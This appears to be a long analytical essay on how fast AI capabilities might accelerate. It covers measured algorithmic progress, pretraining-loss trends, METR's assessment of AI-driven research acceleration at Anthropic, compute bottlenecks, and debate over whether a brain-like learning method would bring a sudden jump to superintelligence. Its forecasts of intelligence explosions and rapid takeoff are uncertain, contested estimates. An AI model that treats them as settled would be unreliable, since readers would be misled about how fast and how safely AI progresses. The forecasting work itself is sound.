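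Thorstad's criticism is therefore strongest against confident predictions that growth will accelerate through many orders of magnitude. It does less to rule out a year or two of very fast progress, which could happen even if each doubling took longer than the last, as in Forethought's example with r at 0.7.

### Where the old pairing may reverse

The old contrast between symbolic AI and brain simulation is more convincing about the arrival of human-level AI than about how fast it would improve afterwards. After reaching human level, a symbolic system might improve quickly, while a simulated brain might soon be followed by many cheaper copies but stay at human level until its owners found another method.

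| Route | Arrival | What the machine can most easily improve | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI | Gradual, as people add rules | Its own readable code | Possibly fast, if it can judge its own changes |
| Whole brain emulation | Possibly sudden, if neuroscience is ready last | The cost, speed and number of copies | Possibly a fast start, then a delay until an extendible method is ready |
| Trained networks | Gradual, as developers add computing power and better methods | The training code and data for the next model | Fast or slow, depending on r and on how many experiments it needs |

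## What progress in trained neural networks has looked like

At a coarse scale, trained networks have improved gradually. Language models went from barely coherent pages to professional work in about eight years, and most of the later versions found paying users. Hanson would expect a smooth record like this from a field that advances by many small innovations, but a few big inventions can produce the same record if their benefits take years to appear. The difference matters because a field that owes most of its progress to two or three inventions might produce another next year or not for decades.

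### Half the compute every eight months

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation measured how well a model predicted text it had not seen, such as Wikipedia articles. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Growth in compute improved the models more than better methods did.

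To separate the two, Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error falls as a network gets bigger and trains on more text:

prediction error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that remains however large both become, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other letters are constants that the analysts fit to the data. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each word of text count for more in later years, so that one parameter in 2020 might count as much as two did in 2018. The rate of algorithmic progress is how fast this value has to grow for the formula to match the historical record.

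This method can estimate an average pace, but it cannot show that the pace was steady, because its formula assumes that. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of the formula in which different kinds of network gain more or less from extra size, and some of these fitted the data about as well. The average is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months per halving. Over ten years, the total saving would be 380-fold at the slowest pace in that range and 17-million-fold at the fastest.

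### Taking the gain apart

On the central estimate, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient over the whole period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They ran ablations, experiments that test how much a component contributes to a system by removing or replacing it. They started with a small modern transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017 and used in today's language models. They then swapped newer components for older ones, including its method of tracking word order and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. For each replacement, they measured how much extra compute the network needed to reach the same prediction error.

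Most components improved efficiency less than twofold, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gives a prediction that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the best-known older design, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. They then added published estimates for improvements they could not test, including better training data and "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The total was then about 76-fold, which is less than 1% of 22,000.

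Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help large systems more than small ones. One is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the same trend continues up to the training runs of 2023, an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute at that scale.

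The other change is a rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more text. In 2020 a team led by the physicist Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any increase in compute on the network. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that the network and the text should grow in equal proportion. The correction made almost no difference to small models, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was worth a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. All the other improvements in their reconstruction are together worth 2.6-fold. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the doublings in that total.

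The 352 is extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, so a small error in the slope of either curve would change it a good deal. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the slopes by a quarter, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. A harder problem is that researchers have spent years learning how to tune large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so a fairer comparison might narrow the gap. Nobody has explained the 6.5-fold difference between Gundlach and colleagues' total and the 22,000.

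### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose somebody invents a new kind of network in 2017, and nobody invents anything else. At the size of that year's largest training runs, it needs a tenth of the compute that the old kind would need. The largest runs become four times as large every year, which is close to the real growth rate, and each fourfold increase doubles the saving.

| Year | Compute in the largest run | What the old kind would need | Saving |
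|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 10 | 10-fold |
| 2018 | 4 | 80 | 20-fold |
| 2020 | 64 | 5,120 | 80-fold |
| 2023 | 4,096 | 2.6 million | 640-fold |

An analyst who compares each year's model with the old kind will find that efficiency doubled every year for six years, while one who compares it with the 2017 network will find no progress in methods. Both calculations are correct. A university group that still has one unit of compute in 2023 gets the same tenfold saving as in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar case with real methods. As training runs grow, transformers with mixture of experts seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but by 0% a year against ordinary transformers, because their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

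How suddenly the saving arrives also depends on when the method is invented. If the imaginary network had first appeared in 2023, when training runs were already 4,096 times as large, its first users would have got the whole 640-fold saving at once. Shulman and Sandberg make the same argument about spare computing power, but for a finished mind instead of a method. The record of language models may look smooth partly because the transformer was invented while training runs were small, so its advantage grew a little each year as compute grew.

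The history fits neither of the old pictures well. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress came in rare jumps between major designs, separated by long periods of minor refinement. But small transformers were already useful and larger ones were more useful still, whereas a brain emulation project would produce nothing useful for a long time before the technique worked.

Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 essay. He attributes much of what people call algorithmic progress to a few large changes, one-time efficiency gains from engineering, and better training data. If he is right, there is no reliable yearly rate of progress to extrapolate, which is consistent with his forecast that a different learning method will overtake language models.

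Other analysts have put the rate far higher than Ho and colleagues did. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, estimated in late 2025 that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 16 and 60 each year. Scher's figure covers everything that goes into a finished model, whereas Ho and colleagues looked only at how well models predict text. His figure also measures how quickly developers can match a capability that already exists. For example, a company might spend 1,000 units of compute to build the first model that passes some exam. A year later, a rival might train a small model on the first one's worked answers and get the same mark with 25 units. Progress at the frontier matters more for an intelligence explosion, and this fortyfold reduction would not help either company build a model better than the best existing one, because there would be no better model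 to copy.

### Signs of acceleration

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text, and the loss is the prediction error that remains at the end. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the seemingly separate techniques in modern AI draw on the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data.

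OpenAI measured its models' loss on the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

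METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to these data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and would take just under one year at the new rate.

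The exact multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten. Part of the contrast comes from how flat the earlier line was. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the line shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. GPT-5.2 is nonetheless clearly more capable. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers and teaches it to reason at length before giving one.

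Pretraining loss doesn't measure this kind of progress, as Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, points out in a reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress happens outside pretraining, and found that among open models that reason before answering, those with equal loss became more capable over time, at about half the rate of the best open models.

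So far, the sevenfold change in the loss has not clearly come with even the smaller change in capability that one might therefore expect. Techkoll reports that two broad indices of capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break at the corresponding time. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, and that improvements in this can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and the two companies test on different text. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

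The indices show earlier accelerations. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four measures. Two lines fit these three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which starts higher and rises two to three times as steeply. A jump followed by a steeper line looks more like the effect of a new technique than of a continuing feedback loop.

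METR tried to test the loop more directly in October 2026 by studying Anthropic, a company whose AI does much of the research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capability was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause.

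A rival explanation is that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that progress in each company's models sped up once, by about twofold, and was roughly steady before and after. OpenAI's speedup came in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with the change at OpenAI, because they were not good enough in 2024. This explanation accounts for the size of the change without any feedback from AI to AI research. It does less to explain the fall in pretraining loss, because pretraining comes before reinforcement learning.

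### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

The steepest recent rise is on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on 240 real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the jobs took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI passes a job if a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best system passed 2.5% of the jobs. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Four months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for the model two releases later in that series.

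Some of this came from better conditions. In the July round, a second AI inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project while its rivals could spend $50. The percentages also make the speedup look larger than it was. Measured as odds, which suit a scale capped at 100%, the score rose by about 29% a month up to July and by about 38% a month after that.

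Scores on such a test can also rise steeply when the underlying ability improves smoothly. Suppose a project has 20 steps and the client rejects it if any of them goes wrong. An AI that gets each step right 83% of the time finishes about 2.4% of projects. At 96%, it finishes about 44%. A modest improvement on each step takes the AI from almost never being worth hiring to being worth a try. Hanson and Yudkowsky described the same sort of threshold for brain emulation. The threshold is much less abrupt for a trained network, because the 83% model could already do easier jobs with fewer steps.

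Models have progressed further on some jobs than on others. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. The loss curve also doesn't show in advance which abilities are about to appear. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capability would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. New abilities can appear abruptly to users even while the loss changes smoothly.

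### Why a smooth arrival could still lead to a fast takeoff

This history doesn't limit how fast progress could be once AI does all the research. A company could improve its models in small steps for years, automate the work of its research staff with another small step, and then make the next steps in days. Whether that happens depends largely on r, the returns to software research.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's Forethought report on a software intelligence explosion draws on Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software. The closest well-measured case was image recognition, with an r of about 1.4. Counting only efficiency understates the return, because better methods also make an AI more capable. But the historical data overstate the return in another way. Researchers had more chips to experiment with every year, and the estimate attributes some of the resulting progress to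 the researchers. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of chips would stop growing.

Davidson and Tom Houlden later settled on a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range is too wide to conclude much from. At 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the one before. At 3.6, it takes about 40% less, and at 0.4, nearly three times as long.

Their model is a Monte Carlo model, like Sandberg's. Besides r, its inputs include how much faster software progress becomes at the moment of full automation, which they set between 2 and 32 times, with a central value of 8. It also uses a guess at how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits, since r has to fall as those limits approach. In about 60% of the runs, better software alone produced more than three years of AI progress, at the recent overall pace, in less than one year. In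 about 20%, it produced more than ten years' worth in that time.

Much of the progress in an intelligence explosion comes from the initial speed-up. Suppose efficiency doubles every eight months with human researchers, the rate that Ho and colleagues found, and automation makes this eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes a month. If r is exactly 1, every later doubling also takes a month, so efficiency doubles twelve times in a year, which would have taken human researchers eight years. If software has supplied half of recent AI progress and chips the other half, this is equivalent to four years of overall AI progress in one year, even though the pace stays constant after the initial speed-up.

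By the same calculation, the thirtyfold gain in Forethought's example with r at 0.7 is about five doublings, or 40 months of human work, which counts as less than two years of overall progress. So a company could make extraordinary gains in a year and still fall short of the three-year mark.

The 60% figure is only as reliable as the ranges it is based on, which are informed guesses. But smooth past progress doesn't rule out an explosion, because it shows how fast people improved the software, and the model covers what happens after people stop doing that work.

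### Whether experiments would run short

The best argument against all this is that a million automated researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. Gundlach and colleagues strengthen this argument. If the most valuable improvements help only at large scale, tests on small networks will not find them. A change that improves a large model might even make a small one worse, so researchers who screened their ideas on small models would discard it. Without more chips, a laboratory could then neither discover another advance like the transformer nor benefit much from it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress for this reason.

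Economists describe the trade-off with a formula for the speed of research when compute is C and research labour is L, each set to 1 today:

speed = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The coefficients of one half reflect the assumption that labour and compute matter equally at the start. The exponent ρ measures how well one can substitute for the other. If ρ is negative, each needs the other, so adding labour alone can raise the speed only up to a limit. The table keeps compute fixed and adds labour.

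| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 2 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Davidson and Houlden's central guess of an eightfold speed-up is impossible in the top row and easily reached in the other two. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on how easily labour can replace compute, which nobody has measured well. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to estimate this from the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The result depends on how one counts experiments. If all research compute counts alike, labour can replace it fairly easily, and there is no ceiling on the speed-up. If only experiments near the size of a company's largest models count, labour and compute are each of limited use without more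 of the other, and there is a ceiling. Data from four companies over ten years are not enough to settle which way of counting is right.

Davidson's reply starts from the second way of counting. Companies have bought far more chips over the years, but their largest models have grown about as fast, so the number of full-size experiments they can run has not risen much. Progress continued anyway, and he argues that one would have expected more of a slowdown by now if full-size experiments were the bottleneck. He adds that better researchers also notice flaws before a run begins, stop a hopeless run after an hour, and learn more from each result. Gains in efficiency also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

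A disclosure from Anthropic gives the last point some support. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than about a tenth of the New York Times figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If a leading model takes that little compute to train, a company with many chips can test many ideas at full size, and can easily reach the scale at which the transformer's advantages become visible.

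The reply is less convincing about how far this can go. Researchers can learn only so much from each experiment, because each contains a limited amount of information. And if companies used their efficiency gains to run more experiments instead of building larger models, they would give up the growth in scale that made most of the transformer's benefit possible.

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to a direct observation. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. However, even the top row of the table allows at most a doubling of pace. Anthropic's compute also grew over the same months, so its researchers don't yet know what happens when labour multiplies without more compute.

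## Whether a learning method taken from the brain would bring a sudden jump

An emulation of a violinist could play the violin on its first day, but a brain-like AGI would start with random connections and have to practise. Its builders would need to know the brain's learning method, which nobody yet knows, but they would not need to scan anyone's brain.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the strongest current case that the speed depends on how machine intelligence is built. He thinks language models will never become general intelligences, however large they get, and that somebody will eventually find a brain-like learning method that produces one. Machines would then go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people at nearly everything within two years, and possibly within a week.

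### The argument and its numbers

Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core. He regards the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as one general learning method that begins almost blank. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. They can also get better at steering an unfamiliar robot by remote control over a few hours of practice, without needing a redesigned brain.

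Byrnes thinks language models lack this core and get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful early but leaves them close to what people already know. A brain-like AGI would not have that early advantage. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself. Most of the work goes into getting such a program to the level of a skilled player. More training then takes it past the best humans with hardly any further research. He expects a brain-like AGI to develop the same way, so until it was almost superhuman, it would do little that language models could not.

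| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Hardware for training and running one system | About one gaming graphics card, though he expects developers to train on something like ten H100s |
| Length of a training run | A couple of weeks |
| Research between the first impressive result and superintelligence | 0–30 person-years |
| Time from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence | 0–2 years |
| Wait until the method arrives | Probably 5–25 years from 2025 |

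The first two rows roughly agree. Byrnes expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. Ten H100s working at full speed would finish that in 23 days. A single gaming card would need almost two years.

The two years in the table cover the end of arrival and all of takeoff. They begin when a brain-like system first does something impressive that language models cannot do. A system that wrote passable essays would have amazed people in 2015 but would attract little attention now. As language models improve, this starting point moves later, so the period is short partly because of where Byrnes begins it.

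### A jump without self-improvement

Byrnes expects that once the method works, making the system more intelligent will take very little effort, which Bostrom would call very low recalcitrance. If 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive system from superintelligence, 30 people could do that research in a year, and a staff of about 50, like Cyc's, could do it in about seven months.

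Other forecasters also expect a fast takeoff, but for the opposite reason. According to Byrnes, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Thirty people could not close it, but a million automated researchers could do a million person-years of work in one year. Both forecasts can give the same date, but only the one in *AI 2027* needs machines to do the research.

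Byrnes accepts that brain-like systems would become good at AI research before the two years were over. He thinks this would only shorten the last part of an already short period, because a machine that can do excellent research already has the general ability to work things out that makes it powerful in every other field. So most of the jump he describes is not an intelligence explosion as defined here, because people would still be doing the research.

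He also doubts that anyone could slow the jump by more than a few months. Tens of thousands of groups could afford the hardware, so if the leading group were cautious, it would have to keep the method secret and use up its lead on testing.

### Does the brain show that a simple method exists?

The human genome has about three billion letters, which a computer can store in 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. This limits how long the recipe for a learning method can be, but not how hard it is to discover. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, arguing that someone could explain the core of a modern language model in a 30-page guide, yet researchers took many years to get from the idea to today's models.

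Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it appeared. If the method consists of, say, 20 innovations, researchers might find a few of them, build an AGI that was very expensive or no better than an unskilled worker, and then take a long time to find the rest. A third participant replied that people who copy a finished machine don't have to follow the order of its invention. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder engines that worked, but someone who rebuilds a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

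This reply shows that a sudden success is possible, but not that it is likely. Researchers who understood only half of the brain's method could fill in the rest with techniques they already had, as AI developers usually do.

People also dispute whether language models lack the core. One commenter quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Byrnes's best evidence that they do lack it is that no known general method would let a system spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, reading and watching videos, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours.

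*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) offers several explanations for why people need so little data, none of which requires a wholly new kind of method:

- People bring a lifetime of experience to each new task. When experimenters disguised the objects in a simple video game, so that players could no longer tell a ladder from a wall, the time people took to finish it rose from under two minutes to over twenty.
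- Brains may learn by imagining the results of their actions. A program that does this, EfficientZero V2, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each.
- Larger networks need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest language models have parameters.

The essay argues that most of these ways to save data require extra computation. It therefore puts the hardware needed to train an AGI at at least 1,000 times the best gaming card. Byrnes replied that his low figure comes mainly from estimating how much calculation the brain does, and that he gives less weight to how little data the brain needs.

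A factor of 1,000 would not weaken his forecast of speed much. A thousand gaming cards equal about 330 H100s, so the project would have to move from a basement to a small data centre, and the jump could be almost as sudden. Hardware would hold the jump back only if the first working system needed close to the largest data centre in existence.

### Is imitation really a separate road?

Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, argues that language models still get most of their ability from imitation, despite the growing use of reinforcement learning. In his made-up example, a network with random parameters would solve a task once in 10^100 attempts. Imitating human text raises the chance to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit of information, imitation supplies about 322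 bits and reinforcement learning about ten.

He bases this partly on experiments in which models without reinforcement learning solved nearly the same problems as models with it, when given up to a thousand tries. He warns that these experiments used older and weaker models. He also acknowledges that the count measures little about usefulness, because the last ten bits separate a system that almost always fails from one that nearly always succeeds.

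The speed of a jump depends more on whether developers of a brain-like method could also use imitation. Greenblatt thinks they could, and that imitation would make an early, inefficient version useful sooner. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere. When a language model reads a sentence in training, it becomes more likely to produce that sentence in the same context. A person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, and a reflex to repeat it would not help them understand.

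The history of Go supports Greenblatt's view. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first trained on human games and then improved by playing itself. It was already superhuman when AlphaZero, which used no human games, appeared. This does not prove that the same mixture of human data and self-play would work for a brain-like method, but developers would have good reason to try it.

### How long it takes to cross the human range

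Greenblatt's main objection is that the first version of a new method would probably be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of 1,000. It would therefore first run in a large data centre, where it could already automate much of AI research. He expects a superintelligence that trains on a gaming card to come more than a year later.

He also used the record of Go to estimate how much extra training it takes to pass the best humans. He estimated from AlphaZero's results that ten times the computation adds two to four standard deviations of skill. If a skilled player is two standard deviations above the average player and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above it, going from the first level to the second would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. He expected slower gains for AI in general, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and at that rate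 the same improvement would take about 38,000 times as much.

How long this takes depends on the starting point. The last column below assumes that the largest data centre grows 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate for the world's AI computing capacity.

| Extra computation needed | Hardware needed if the first system trains on one gaming card | Wait if the first system fills the largest data centre |
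|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 10 H100s | 3.6 years |
| 300-fold | 100 H100s | 6 years |
| 38,000-fold | 13,000 H100s | 11 years |

In the middle column, a large AI company already owns everything it needs, so even the slowest climb could take only weeks. In the last column, the company has to wait for new chips, although better algorithms would shorten the wait. Byrnes and Greenblatt expect the climb to start on different hardware, so they could agree about every step of it and still disagree about its speed.

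The comparison with AlphaZero also has limits. One version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to better than the best in 25 hours of training. But chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to cross the human range, and only the last few steps were that quick. Go also gives unusually fast and clear feedback. A program can play millions of games at full speed, and each has a clear winner, whereas someone learning to run a company may wait years to find out whether a decision was right.

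Byrnes answered part of Greenblatt's objection in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). If new methods usually start out very inefficient, the learning algorithm behind language models should have improved many times. Byrnes finds that such improvements have yielded less than a tenfold gain since 2018, apart from the transformer and the correction to its balance of model size and training data. For example, a hobbyist can now train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73, about 1/600 of the original cost in 2019. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six and better training data for a factor of eight, which leaves a factor of about twelve for better algorithms and code. He infers that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a method allows, and that a brain-like method would also improve quickly.

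He does not consider this strong evidence, and he has no experience of training language models. His own figures are also consistent with a slower start. He thinks engineers could make a hasty first program about 20 times more efficient just by improving its code, and he finds a further fivefold gain from better algorithms in the GPT-2 example. Together these make a factor of 100, which is not very far from Greenblatt's 1,000. But if each experiment takes two weeks on ten chips, researchers could gain this much far sooner than they did with language models.

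### Why nobody has found it yet

Paul Christiano objects that people rarely overlook a very valuable method for long. Investors and rivals search for such methods, so somebody usually finds a poor version as soon as it is possible and makes money from it. Others then improve it step by step. Byrnes concedes that exceptions are rare, but he cites wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and perhaps nuclear chain reactions as examples.

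Byrnes's first two examples are weak, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on better suitcases or digital money. Nuclear chain reactions are a better comparison, because engineers could not use them until physicists understood the nucleus. Gaps in our understanding of the brain might delay AI in the same way. But Byrnes also says that researchers have worked on the cortex for decades and spent billions of dollars. The longer they go without finding the answer, the less likely it is to be simple, although an answer that is simple to state can still be hard to find.

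Christiano's second objection extends Katja Grace's point about spare computing power to speed, size and copying. He argues that developers would use these advantages before their system reached human level and have little left to add afterwards. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if something still held the system back, and he cannot see what that would be. Greenblatt answers that inefficiency would hold back early versions. Byrnes also points out that neuroscientists have published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. He thinks that once researchers understood the main idea, they could quickly look up any trick they were missing.

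### What the Riemann hypothesis adds

Byrnes argued in 2025 that a valuable discovery can take a long time. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unproven despite a million-dollar prize. He added that the proof need not be complicated, since many elegant proofs were hard to find.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines. Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s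 most famous problem*. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that the argument uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

Byrnes's narrow point still holds, because a famous problem with a large prize did stay open for 167 years. But the problem no longer supports his suggestion that the missing idea may be simple, because the only known proof is enormous. Somebody may still find a short proof, but the length of a proof would not show how complicated the brain's learning method is.

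The proof is harder to reconcile with what he said about language models. In 2025 he wrote that imitation has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and that it was unclear how to get much beyond it. In the summer of 2026, before the Riemann proof, he argued in the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that mathematicians could follow AI's earlier mathematical results with concepts they already had. By contrast, he wrote, AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of its games in 72 hours of training. The Riemann proof partly fits his description of the earlier results, since it relies heavily on human number theory. But it goes well beyond what people knew, and mathematicians may need years to understand it.

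Byrnes still holds that people can work things out over long periods in a way that language models never will, but he admits he finds it hard to predict from this what the models will fail to do. Until he can, new achievements by language models won't refute his view or give others much reason to accept it.

### If language models find the method

Byrnes expected language models to help find the new method only in the way that programming tools and search engines do. Claude did more than that for Alpöge. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres also mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which took a single prompt.

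To test a learning method, researchers have to build the system and see how well it learns, because no program can certify that an idea about intelligence is right, as one can for a mathematical proof. But if Byrnes's low estimate of the computing power needed is right, the largest data centre could train about 150,000 candidate systems at once, with ten chips for each, and finish in a few weeks. That would make language models more likely to find the method, provided they can think of good candidates.

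Byrnes replies that he would expect the same jump whoever found the method. He may be right about the method itself, but a company whose language models found it would already have automated much of its research, and could run millions of copies of the new system on the chips it had bought for the old one. The jump might then be even faster than Byrnes expects, but it would come in the middle of an intelligence explosion that trained networks had already started.

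## Which observations would tell a gradual route from a sudden one

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about a method nobody has found, so neither can use it to prove the other wrong. But some observations people can make before anyone finds it would favour one side.

On a gradual route, each version of a machine does a little more than the last, and people use every version. On a sudden route, machines built by the method that eventually succeeds do almost nothing useful until one missing ingredient is ready, and then make most of the remaining progress within a year or two.

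| Observation | How to measure it | If the route is gradual | If the route is sudden | When people could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of unfinished systems | Yearly revenue from the method before human level | Grow for years | Near zero until the method works | Years ahead |
| Size of single improvements | Replace one component and see how much more compute the system needs | Many small gains | One or two gains much larger than the rest | Often years after the invention |
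| Scarce input | Whether more chips would let the project finish sooner | Computing power | Understanding or data, with chips plentiful | Years ahead |
| Cost of the first working system | Running cost per hour against the wage for the same work | Above the wage | Far below the wage | Roughly in advance, from the hardware it should need |
| Gap between animal and human emulations | Time from the first validated mouse to the first human | A decade or more | Months | Once a mouse emulation works |
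| Lead of the first group | Time until a rival matches it, and how much less capable the rival is meanwhile | Rival nearly as capable | Rival far less capable | Quickly for products on sale, late for secret systems |
| Response of research | Change in pace when only researchers, or only chips, multiply | Extra researchers soon run short of experiments | Extra researchers keep speeding up progress on the same chips | Partly now, mostly once AI can do whole research projects |

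These tests can give conflicting results because arrival and takeoff can have different speeds. Sales, the size of improvements and the gap between animals and humans mostly concern arrival. Scarcity, cost, the lead and the response of research are more informative about takeoff.

### Sales, costs and leads

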